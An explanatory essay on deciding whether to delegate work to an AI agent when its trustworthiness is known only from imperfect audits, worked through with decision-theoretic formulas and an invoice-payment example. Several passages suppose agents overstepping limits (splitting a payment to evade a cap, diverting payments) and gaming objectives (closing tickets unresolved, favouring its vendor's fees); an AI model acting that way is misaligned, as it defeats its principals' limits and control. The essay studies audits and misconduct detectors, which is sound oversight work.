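# When to delegate to an AI agent whose trustworthiness is known only from imperfect audits

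## What is an audit-based decision to delegate?

An audit-based decision to delegate is the choice of whether to hand work to an AI agent when the evidence of its trustworthiness comes from tests and reviews that can be wrong. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or moving money, on someone's behalf. For example, a firm's agent might read each supplier invoice, match it to an order and propose a payment, which a clerk then approves. The finance director wants to let the agent pay without the clerk's approval. She has never seen it work alone, and her only evidence is a test report that it handled 79 of 80 trial payments correctly.

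Real reports look much like this. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave each of 12 AI models a wallet and 80 payment tasks in a market of simulated sellers, some of which overcharged or asked for a second payment for the same goods. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Some enterprises already let AI carry out such work from end to end with minimal human intervention, according to *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, a survey of accounts-payable software by the analyst firm Forrester. The director still has to work out how far a score of 79 out of 80 justifies letting an agent deal with her suppliers and spend her money.

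She, or the firm she acts for, is the principal, meaning the person or body that decides whether to hand over the work and bears the consequences. The agent is the AI system that would do the work. Delegating means letting the agent act without the principal deciding each action. An audit is any test or review, before or during use, whose result is evidence about the agent's trustworthiness. The 80 trial payments and a review of last month's payment log are both audits.

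Delegating differs from taking advice. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots", which act. As long as the clerk approves each payment, a bad proposal costs the firm money only if the clerk misses it. Once the agent pays by itself, nobody checks the payment first, and nobody can reverse a settled payment on the payment systems measured in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026). But the firm would lose the benefit of delegating if it kept the approval step. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains that an agent needs some freedom of action before its speed or better knowledge is useful to the principal, and that this same freedom causes the trouble when the agent's goals are misaligned.

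### Where the problem comes from

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Kolt traces the theory to papers by Stephen Ross in 1973 and by Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Jensen and Meckling's subject as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do a job and delegates some decisions to it. The relationship has costs when the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends money on bonding, which means binding itself to behave, as a contractor does by posting a deposit. The remaining cost is the residual loss, the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

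In this theory the agent already has goals of its own, and the principal cannot fully observe what it does. The main question is therefore how to write a contract whose rewards and penalties make good work the agent's best option. Korinek and Balwit argue that AI raises the more basic question of how to give the agent the right goals to begin with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the problem remains even if the agent has no private interests, because nobody can write down an objective completely and the agent pursues the written one. The agent also acts on information that the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page.

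Rewards and penalties, economists' main tool, may not affect an AI agent's behavior. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 difficult exam questions, along with threats or promises of a tip of up to a trillion dollars. Results on individual questions varied by up to 36 percentage points, but overall performance did not improve meaningfully. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 60 office-assistant tasks on two models, 240 runs in all, and found no detectable effect of incentive wording on verified success (p = 0.62; the usual threshold is 0.05). These experiments tested promised rewards that nobody paid, and 240 runs could miss a small effect. Developers do use rewards to shape models during training, but a firm that rents a finished agent takes no part in that training.

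A fine also requires an identifiable party to penalize. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should be able to hold AI agents themselves accountable, and that this first requires identifying discrete agents with stable, coherent goals. It is unclear whether a thousand copies of one model, started in the morning and stopped at night, would qualify. The firm can sue the vendor, which may recover some of the loss and make the vendor more careful with its next product, but this gives the agent now paying the invoices no reason to behave differently.

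Copying, however, helps the principal test an AI agent. The principal can put identical copies through hundreds of trials, and no copy learns from what happened to another, whereas a job applicant can sit a trial only once or twice and remembers it. Chen and colleagues put every model through 80 transactions, some with dishonest sellers, which few employers could do for every applicant. But copies share their faults, so a weakness that the trials miss will be in every copy the principal uses.

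A test result also goes out of date. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that, unlike in human delegation, the agent is not fixed when the principal hands over the work. Vendors replace models every few months. In the payment tests of Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 25. Each model attempted each task only once, so part of that gap may be luck. A newer version is not guaranteed to do better, and a report on 5.1, good or bad, is weak evidence about 5.2.

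### What "trustworthy" covers

A trustworthy agent is able and disposed to do the delegated work as the principal would want. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief in an agent's capability to carry out a task in line with "explicit constraints and implicit intent". This definition can be divided into competence, staying within authority, and shared aims.

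Competence is the plainest of these. The invoice agent has to tell a duplicate bill from a repeat order and get the exchange rate right. Shared aims concern what the agent uses its competence for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved. An invoice agent told to clear the backlog could similarly pay disputed bills. Staying within authority means respecting limits even where crossing them would serve the firm. If the director caps payments at 5,000 and the agent settles a genuine bill of 12,000 in three parts, the supplier receives the right sum, but the agent has used a power that the director withheld. Often the limits are unwritten. Kolt asks what exactly a user authorises by telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform.

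An agent can do well on one part of the work and badly on another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks built around a tight budget but only 7 of the 26 built around dishonest sellers. Its total score of 58 out of 80 doesn't show this difference. The tests also used small simulated purchases, so they are good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with wide authority and large sums.

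The principal can model trustworthiness in two ways. She can treat it as a fixed yes-or-no property and use the audit to update her probability that the agent is trustworthy. Or she can treat it as a failure rate, the share of tasks on which the agent does something she would not accept, and use the audit as a sample to estimate that rate.

The choice matters when there is more than one task. Say the director puts the chance of a bad payment tomorrow at 20%. If the agent fails on each payment independently with a 20% chance, the chance of ten good payments in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If instead there is a 20% chance that the agent always fails and an 80% chance that it never does, the chance of ten good payments is 80%, and she will learn from the first payment which kind of agent she has.

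The yes-or-no model suits questions about aims and hidden faults, such as whether the agent would divert money if it could or whether someone has tampered with it. It also suits the decision whether to approthe agent at all. Failure rates suit routine competence, where the director needs to know how many errors to expect and how much checking they justify. An agent that fails one task in 80 would mishandle about 62 of 5,000 invoices, if the invoices were as hard as the test. A principal can also combine the two models by calling an agent trustworthy if its failure rate is below some limit, say one in a thousand, and then estimating how probable that is.

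### Degrees of belief and two kinds of mistake

In the yes-or-no model, the agent is either trustworthy or not, and the director's 80% confidence is her degree of belief that it is. She would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the agent turns out to be trustworthy. Her prior is this probability before she reads the test report, and her posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating the prior to the posterior.

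Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose paying an invoice early earns a discount of 20 if the invoice is genuine and loses 100 if it is forged. If nine in ten such invoices are genuine, paying early has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

How much a test report should change the director's opinion of an agent depends on how often the test is wrong. It can pass an untrustworthy agent or fail a trustworthy one. The catch rate is the probability that an audit fails an untrustworthy agent. If 100 untrustworthy invoice agents took the trial and 70 failed, the catch rate would be 70%. The false-alarm rate is the probability that an audit fails a trustworthy agent, perhaps because a scanned invoice in the trial was illegible. The same terms apply to a check on single outputs, such as a screen that flags suspicious invoices.

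Vendors and testers often report a single "accuracy" figure instead, the share of all verdicts that were right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices are bad, and three screens check them.

| Screen | Bad invoices missed (of 20) | Good invoices flagged (of 980) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which flags nothing | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 5 | 15 | 98% | 75% | 1.5% |
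| C | 0 | 20 | 98% | 100% | 2.0% |

All three screens are 98% accurate. If a bad invoice costs thousands and a false flag takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, C is worth far more than the others, and A is worth nothing. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The same screen A would be only 50% accurate on a batch in which half the invoices are bad.

Some testers score different kinds of mistake separately. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has AI models build a tool for screening invoices and tests it on 60 of them. It scores the catch rate separately from accuracy because missing a bad invoice is the costly error in this work. Srivastava and Paul compared two judges on four kinds of misconduct that show in an agent's stated reasoning. A language model caught 26% on average and wrongly flagged 13.3% of clean cases, while a simpler pattern-matcher caught 20% with no false alarms. They decline to call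 either judge better without knowing how much harm each kind of mistake does, which seems right.

Even a catch rate can be an average over very different kinds of misconduct. The full set of payment detectors that Srivastava and Paul built and tested flagged 6.5% of clean sessions. It caught 96% of sessions with replayed payments but only 3% of those in which a genuine seller overcharged, so it was no better than random flagging at catching overcharging. A firm mainly worried about overcharging would learn little from the average of the two catch rates.

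### The director's choice in numbers

Invented numbers make the choice something one can calculate. They come from no real firm and no real audit.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Gain from delegating to a trustworthy agent | 10 |
| Loss from delegating to an untrustworthy agent | 90 |
| Value of keeping the work | 0 |
| Prior probability that the agent is trustworthy | 80% |
| Catch rate of the audit | 80% |
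| False-alarm rate of the audit | 5% |

The unit could be thousands of dollars. The gain is mostly clerks' time, and the loss is mostly money the firm cannot get back. The loss is deliberately set larger than the gain because paying a genuine invoice correctly saves a few minutes, while paying a forged one can cost the whole sum. Keeping the work means leaving the clerk's approval in place, which counts as zero, and the gain and loss are measured from there. The agent is treated as either trustworthy or not. The two 80% figures match by coincidence, since one is the director's belief about this agent and the other describes how the audit performs on untrustworthy agents in general.

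She can use these figures to find her delegation threshold, the probability of trustworthiness above which delegating is worth more than keeping the work, and check whether her own probability is above or below it.

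## How trustworthy must an agent be before delegating pays?

Let p be the director's probability that the agent is trustworthy. Let G be the gain from delegating to a trustworthy agent and L the loss from delegating to an untrustworthy one, both measured against keeping the work. Delegating then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, it is 90/100, or 90%. The director is only 80% confident that the agent is fine, so delegating has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, and she should keep the clerk's approval in place. One bad outcome cancels nine good ones, and at 80% confidence she can expect only four good ones for each bad one.

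The same reasoning gives a limit on the failure rate. Suppose each task done acceptably gains 10, each failure loses 90, and the agent fails on a share f of its tasks. The expected value per task is (1 − f) × 10 − f × 90 = 10 − 100f, so delegating is worthwhile if the agent fails on fewer than 10% of tasks. In general, if a success gains G and a failure loses L, f must be below G/(G + L). If the director is unsure of f, she can use its expected value. An agent known to fail on 8% of tasks is worth 2 per task, and so is one that is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0% or 16%.

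She can also apply the limit to each kind of task separately. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI system's error varies by task. Its rule has the same form, in that a user who knows the error on each task should delegate only the tasks where it is at or below a cutoff. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 2% of bills from regular suppliers and 25% of bills from new ones, and 80 of every 100 bills are from regular suppliers. Its overall failure rate is 6.6%, so delegating all 100 bills is worthwhile, with an expected value of 340. Delegating only the 80 regular ones has an expected value of 640.

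### How the threshold moves

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain.

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Delegation threshold | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Doubling both the gain and the loss leaves the threshold unchanged. Higher stakes raise it only when the loss grows faster than the gain, as it usually does with payments. Suppose letting the agent pay a bill saves $5 of a clerk's time, whatever the amount, and paying a forged bill costs the whole sum. The threshold is then 90% for a $45 bill and 99.9% for a $4,995 bill.

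*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) builds this into its rules for when an agent may act alone. The agent must be likely enough to be acting within its instructions and authority, and the required probability may rise with the severity of the action but never fall. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the loss, with the gain fixed, adds roughly another nine to the required probability, for example raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

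The threshold falls when the alternative to delegating gets worse. If keeping the work is worth K instead of zero, and the other values are unchanged, delegating is better when p > (L + K)/(G + L). Suppose the clerk resigns and the firm will lose 20 in late fees while the post is empty. K is then −20, and the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. At 80% confidence, the director still expects to lose 10 by delegating, but she would lose 20 by waiting for a new clerk. She should therefore delegate, though she has learned nothing new about the agent. If she instead found a way to make the clerk's work worth 5 more, the threshold would rise to 95%.

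### Beliefs, values and reach

A single probability of trustworthiness leaves out why the agent might do badly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates three things a principal may be unsure about. The agent's beliefs may be inaccurate, as when it takes a forged invoice for a genuine one. Its values may differ from hers. Its reach, meaning the acts available to it, may be wider or narrower than hers.

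The most demanding standard for delegation in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) is "valuing" the agent. A principal values an agent if, before she knows what it believes, she expects its choice in every possible decision to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney.

Take an agent that wants exactly what the principal wants, so that only its beliefs are in doubt. For this case, Dorst and colleagues prove that valuing is equivalent to a condition called total trust. A principal totally trusts an agent if, for any quantity X and any number t,

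E[X | the agent's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

Here E is the principal's expected value, and the bar means "given that". If the director totally trusts the agent and learns that it expects a change of supplier to save at least 100, she should expect the change to save at least 100 too.

An example shows why valuing requires this. Suppose that, on learning that the agent's estimate was at least 100, the director would expect to save only 80 by changing supplier. Suppose also that the agent must choose between changing supplier and a guaranteed saving of 90, and that its estimate is never between 90 and 100. Whenever its estimate is at least 100, it changes supplier, and she expects to save 80. Otherwise it takes the 90. Her expected saving from delegating is therefore below the 90 she could have had by deciding herself, so there is at least one decision she should not hand over. Dorst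 and colleagues also prove the converse, that total trust is enough for valuing.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate total trust with two possible states of the world, a and b. The principal thinks them equally likely. The agent's beliefs depend on which state is the true one:

| True state | Agent's probability of a | Agent's probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Someone must bet on a or on b, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. For the principal, either bet has an expected value of zero. If a is true, the agent expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on a, so it bets on a and wins. If b is true, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from betting on b, so it bets on b and also wins. Delegating is therefore worth 1 to the principal.

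The agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the principal's in both states, so she also values it for every other decision about a and b. Valuing it requires only that delegating leave her no worse off, and in some decisions she gains nothing. Suppose a means that an invoice is genuine and b that it is forged, and that paying a genuine invoice gains her 10 while paying a forged one loses her 90. Paying is then worthwhile only if the invoice is more than 90% likely to be genuine. The agent is never more than 80% sure that it is, so it never pays. The principal, at 50%, would not have paid either, so delegating makes no difference to her.

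Total trust requires the agent's opinions to track the truth, but the principal need not copy them. In this example the agent assigns 80% probability to a only when a is true, so a principal who learned that its probability was 80% would become certain of a. Dorst and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that always assigns 20% to whichever state is true. It would lose every such bet, and a principal who knew this should decide for herself.

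Total trust is still hard to satisfy, because X can be any quantity. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. For a single quantity, they prove that totally trusting someone's estimate is equivalent to expecting it to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They conjecture that total trust on one question would justify handing over every decision that depends only on that question.

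### Delegating every decision and delegating one kind

Valuing an agent is even harder when its values differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a principal values an agent if and only if the agent prefers one act to another whenever she would do so after learning its beliefs and values. If the agent thinks one event is more probable than a second, she must also not think the first is less probable than the second once she knows the agent's beliefs and values. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

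The proof turns any disagreement into a decision that the principal should have kept. Suppose that, after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the director would contest a disputed bill, whereas the agent would settle it to clear the queue. We can then construct a choice between two acts that differ only when the agent has those beliefs and values, in which case one contests the bill and the other settles it. The agent chooses the act that settles, and the director expects to do worse than if she had chosen the other act herself. Valuing the agent covers every possible decision, so this one is enough to rule it out, even if such a bill would arrive once in ten years and cost $50.

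Two of the theorem's assumptions limit where it applies. The first is that acts can be combined freely, which makes the constructed choice available. The second is that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The agent in the two-state example lacks this certainty, because in state a it gives a 20% probability to a state in which its beliefs would be different. This is why the principal can value the agent even though her opinions would differ from the agent's after she learned them.

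Few principals need to hand over every decision. The director wants help with invoices, and for that she can accept an agent whose values differ from hers. Suppose the clerk misses ten forged invoices a month, at a cost of 100 each, and an agent would miss four. But the agent favours its vendor's payment service, which adds 200 a month in fees. She loses 1,000 a month with the clerk and would lose 600 with the agent, so delegating pays despite the extra fees. The same agent would be a bad choice for picking the firm's payment service. Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases to hiring a financial adviser whose fees the client would prefer not to pay.

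Their rain example shows that delegating can be right even where principal and agent would disagree about some of the decisions. A principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Someone will offer her a bet that wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't, but she does not yet know x. The agent shares her values and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes that it is badly underconfident: if it reports 60%, rain is certain, and if it reports 40%, rain is impossible. The agent accepts the bet whenever its probability of rain is above x. Her expected winnings for three values of x are:

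| x | She decides without the agent | The agent decides | She hears the agent's forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Delegating is never worse than deciding without the agent, so she values the agent for bets on rain. But at x = 0.9, if the agent puts the chance of rain at 60%, it refuses a bet that she would take if she knew the forecast, because she would then be certain of winning 0.1.

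The last column also shows what she gives up by delegating. If hearing the forecast and deciding for herself costs nothing, it is at least as good as delegating for every x. The equivalent for the invoice director is to let the agent propose payments and have the clerk approve them. Delegating is better only if the clerk's time costs more than the errors he would correct.

### When the agent's reach changes the decisions

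So far the principal and the agent have faced the same decisions, but an agent with more reach will face different ones. An invoice agent that works at night can take discounts that expire before the clerk arrives, and it may also receive offers from suppliers' agents that no clerk would have seen. The director should therefore compare how well she would handle the decisions she would face with how well the agent would handle its own.

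Herrmann and colleagues give an example with boxes of money, some of which contain losses. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box if its expected value is at least zero. Alice can reach three boxes, only one of which has a positive expected value, 2. Bob can reach the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If each is offered one of their reachable boxes at random, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9. Even if Bob were misaligned and kept 1 each time for himself, Alice would still do better by delegating to him.

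Reach can also make delegation worse. Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal who values an agent may still be right not to delegate if the agent's reach leads to systematically worse situations than she would face herself. An agent with authority to negotiate contracts can commit the firm to a bad one, even if it judges each offer well. In the director's formula, the agent's accuracy and values affect the probability p, while its reach changes G and L. If a wider mandate doubles the gain to 20 but raises the loss from 90 to 380, the threshold for delegating rises from 90% to 95%.

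Herrmann and colleagues compare the two parties with a score that can mislead a principal. The score is the total size of a party's mistakes minus the total size of its correct acceptances, so lower is better. Turning down a good gamble counts as a mistake, even though the principal loses nothing by it. Suppose an agent would earn the principal 2 on average with no losing bets, but would pass up gains of 3. Its score is 3 − 2 = 1. If she would earn 1 by herself and pass up nothing, her score is −1. Going by the score, she would keep the work, although the agent would earn her twice as much. Comparing average payoffs avoids this problem, and in the box example it leads to the same decision as the score.

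### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

The theorems about valuing assume that both principal and agent maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how much someone wants an outcome. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, since a neural network might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its preferences with the context. They argue that the theory still describes how a rational principal would delegate, and that their results set a lower bound on how hard it is to delegate. If delegating everything needs near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and easy to understand, it should be at least as hard when the agent is opaque and inconsistent.

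This reply strongly supports the negative conclusion about delegating every decision, but gives weaker support to the positive conclusion that a misaligned agent can be worth using for one kind of work. The positive conclusion depends on predicting what the agent will do in that work, and an agent whose preferences shift with context is harder to predict.

The threshold formula requires only a probability of good and bad results, and it works whether or not the agent maximises anything. A cautious director would therefore estimate this probability from how the agent has behaved on the work in question, and estimate it again if the work changes. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a perfect record on tight budgets in the payment tests of Chen and colleagues. That record would support letting it buy from approved suppliers within a limit, but would be little evidence for letting it deal with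 dishonest sellers.

### Losses that are irreversible or have no limit

An agent must be more trustworthy before a user lets it take actions that can't be undone. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could move a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The gain is almost the same either way, but the possible loss is much larger if the agent deletes the file.

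*Metis AI* (2026) argues that expected value underrates irreversibility even when the estimated size of the loss is correct. It draws on the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who in 1994 compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Someone who commits now gives up the chance to wait and learn more. A calculation that compares only "delegate" with "never delegate" leaves out the value of that chance.

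Suppose the director in the running example is now 95% confident that the agent is trustworthy. Delegating now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so by the simple rule she should go ahead. But suppose that by waiting a month she would find out for certain whether the agent is trustworthy, and would lose only a tenth of the gain. She would then delegate only to a trustworthy agent, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, and she should wait. When she has this option, delegating now is best only if she is more than 98.9% confident.

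This is an objection to leaving the option of waiting out of the calculation, and expected value gives the right answer once that option is included. The higher threshold also depends on the director learning something while she waits. If she will learn nothing new, she loses part of the gain by waiting a month and gets no protection in return.

Losses with no clear limit are harder to handle. As L grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and if the possible loss is infinite, only certainty is enough. The formula may not even give an answer, because keeping the work might also carry some tiny chance of the same disaster, which would make both expected values minus infinity. A firm's own losses are limited to what it owns, but a loss that bankrupts it may be far worse than the sum of money suggests. If losing 90 would close the business, and the director considers that 49 times as bad as gaining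 10 is good, she should use a loss of 490 and a threshold of 98%.

If she cannot put a number on how bad the worst case would be, she can take a cautious approach and set a ceiling on the probability of disaster. She would reject any arrangement that exceeds it, whatever the expected gain, and compare the rest by expected value. The ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, and she has to apply it to the option of not delegating too, because a tired clerk can also approve a ruinous payment.

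### When there is no defensible prior

The director's 80% may be little more than a guess, and an audit cannot supply the prior she starts from. But she only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the 90% threshold. If she and her colleagues give estimates ranging from 60% to 85%, all of them are below the threshold, and the firm should keep the work.

The decision is hard when the range of estimates includes the threshold. If reasonable estimates run from 70% to 97%, delegating is worth somewhere between −20 and 7. A cautious rule uses the lowest estimate and keeps the work. The same rule can be applied to failure rates. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* holds that organisations with a lot at stake do not delegate on their average estimate alone, and models this with an upper bound that the true error very probably does not exceed. Suppose the director's average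 estimate of the failure rate is 4% and her upper bound is 12%. At 4%, delegating has an expected gain of 6 per task, but the upper bound is above the 10% limit, so the cautious rule rejects it. If 4% is right, she forgoes that gain on every task.

The principal must also choose how cautious to be, and whether to delegate can depend entirely on that choice. In the *Friend or Foe* (2025) model of delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown, the best policy moves from full trust to full distrust as the principal gives more weight to the worst case.

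A principal with no prior could compare only the worst result of each option. Delegating could cost her 90 and keeping the work is worth zero, so she would keep it. But this rule rejects every agent that could be untrustworthy, however good its record. It also looks safe only because keeping the work has a known value. If keeping the clerk could cost the firm 100 through forged bills that he misses, she would delegate under the same rule to an agent she knows nothing about, which I would not call cautious. A rough range of probabilities, even a wide one, is a better basis for the decision.

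## What is an audit worth?

The director is 80% confident in the invoice agent and needs to be 90% confident before she delegates. Her audit has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. To see what its result would tell her, imagine 100 agents, each of which she would trust to the same degree. About 80 are trustworthy and 20 are not, and the audit sorts them like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
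|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Untrustworthy | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The agent therefore passes with a probability of 0.80. Of the 80 agents that pass, 76 are trustworthy, so her posterior after a pass is 76/80, or 95%. After a fail it is 4/20, or 20%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols. If p is the prior, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

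P(trustworthy | pass) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

After a pass, delegating has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so she delegates. After a fail, it would be 0.20 × 10 − 0.80 × 90 = −70, so she keeps the work, which is worth zero. Before she knows the result, her expected value is 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 0 = 4. Without an audit, she would keep the work and get zero. The audit is therefore worth 4, the most she should pay for it.

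Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call this figure the expected value of sample information. They value each possible result by how much better the decision maker does by acting on it than by sticking to her original choice, and average these values. A result that doesn't change her choice is worth nothing. For the director, that result is a fail, because she was already going to keep the work, so all of the audit's value comes from the chance of a pass. If the audit costs 1, her net gain from buying it is 3.

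A perfect audit would pass every trustworthy agent and no others, so it would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. No test of this agent can be worth more than that. The director's audit is worth 4 less. She loses 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 on average because it fails some trustworthy agents, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 90 = 3.6 because it passes some untrustworthy ones. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that once she has this audit, no additional testing can be worth more than this shortfall of 4.

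Unlike the delegation threshold, the value of an audit grows with the stakes. Doubling both the gain and the loss doubles the value of the audit, to 8.

### An informative audit can be worthless

Suppose the audit catches only half of untrustworthy agents, with the same 5% of false alarms. Of the 100 imagined agents, 76 trustworthy and 10 untrustworthy ones would now pass, so a pass would raise the director's confidence from 80% to 76/86, or about 88%. That is still below 90%, so she would keep the work. She would also keep it after a fail. Since no result changes her decision, she should pay nothing for this audit.

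The catch rate at which an audit starts to be worth something follows from the value of delegating only after a pass:

p(1 − a)G − (1 − p)(1 − c)L = 7.6 − 18(1 − c).

This is zero when 1 − c = 7.6/18, so the break-even catch rate is about 57.8%. Above that, each extra percentage point in the catch rate adds 0.18, and each extra percentage point of false alarms subtracts 0.08. She should therefore accept up to 2.25 more points of false alarms for each point added to the catch rate.

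Whether an audit is worth buying depends on what the director fears. An audit with catch rates as uneven as those of Srivastava and Paul's payment detectors would be worth buying if her only worry were replayed payments, but worthless if it were overcharging.

The prior matters as much as the audit's accuracy. The table keeps the catch rate at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 5%:

| Prior | Best choice without an audit | Value of this audit | Value of a perfect audit |
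|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Keep the work | 0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | Keep the work | 1.25 | 7.0 |
| 80% | Keep the work | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | Either | 6.75 | 9.0 |
| 95% | Delegate | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 99% | Delegate | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The audit is worth most to a director whose prior is exactly at the threshold, because she has the least reason to prefer either choice. Below a prior of about 65.5% she would not delegate even after a pass, and above about 99.3% she would delegate even after a fail, so in both ranges the audit cannot change her decision. With a prior of 95% she would delegate without an audit, so all of its value comes from the chance of a fail.

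The decision analyst Ronald Howard made a similar point in a 1966 essay, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Howard asks what the company should pay to learn one of these numbers before it bids. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to its expected profit, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is worth much more to know, though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can then decide whether to win the contract and at what price. For the same reason, a long audit report that answers many questions about an agent may be worth less to the director than a single test for the one fault that would change her mind.

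### When the audit covers only part of the work

The catch rate may also depend on how much there is to check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, study AI-written documents that a reviewer can check only in part. The reviewer picks some claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true. A reliable document always passes, but an unreliable one also passes if the reviewer picks none of its false claims, which becomes more likely as the document gets longer. Their threshold for accepting a document that passes has the same formula as the delegation threshold.

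A test of the model used documents assembled from claims in two fact-checking datasets. Half of the documents were reliable, and half contained two false claims each. A simulated reviewer checked five claims per document. When the length rose from 10 claims to 80, the share of unreliable documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%. The overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, but a pass became weaker evidence, with the probability that a passing document was reliable falling from 82% to 53%. The labels were known and the reviewer never made a mistake, so these results confirm the arithmetic but do not show how well real reviewers perform.

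The director would face the same problem if her audit were a review of the agent's payment log. Suppose an untrustworthy agent diverts two payments, and a reviewer reads five entries at random and never errs, so there are no false alarms. In a log of 10 payments, the catch rate is 78% and the review is worth 4 to her. In a log of 20, the catch rate is 45% and the review is worthless. In a log of 80, the reviewer would have to read at least 27 entries for the review to be worth anything.

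The length of an agent's log matters most when faults are rare. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims false at every document length, the probability that a passing document was reliable fell only from 82% to 76% as documents got longer. Similarly, a small sample will usually expose an agent that mishandles a fifth of its invoices, however long the log.

### Where to put the pass mark

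Many audits produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as a pass. The relevant number is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a score if the agent is trustworthy divided by its probability if the agent is untrustworthy. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent is trustworthy after the audit are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Delegating is then worthwhile when

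likelihood ratio > (1 − p)L / (pG).

For the director, the right-hand side is (0.2 × 90)/(0.8 × 10) = 2.25. She should delegate only if a trustworthy agent is more than 2.25 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to get the score.

Suppose her audit gives scores out of 100, distributed as follows:

| Score | Share of trustworthy agents | Share of untrustworthy agents | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
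| 95–100 | 50% | 4% | 12.5 |
| 90–94 | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| 85–89 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 80–84 | 4% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Below 80 | 1% | 60% | 0.02 |

A pass mark of 85 gives the rates she started with, a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. But scores from 85 to 89 have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so she should not delegate to an agent that scores in that range. Her pass mark should be 90:

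| Pass mark | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 1% | 0.7 |
| 85 | 80% | 5% | 4.0 |
| 90 | 90% | 20% | 4.6 |
| 95 | 96% | 50% | 3.3 |

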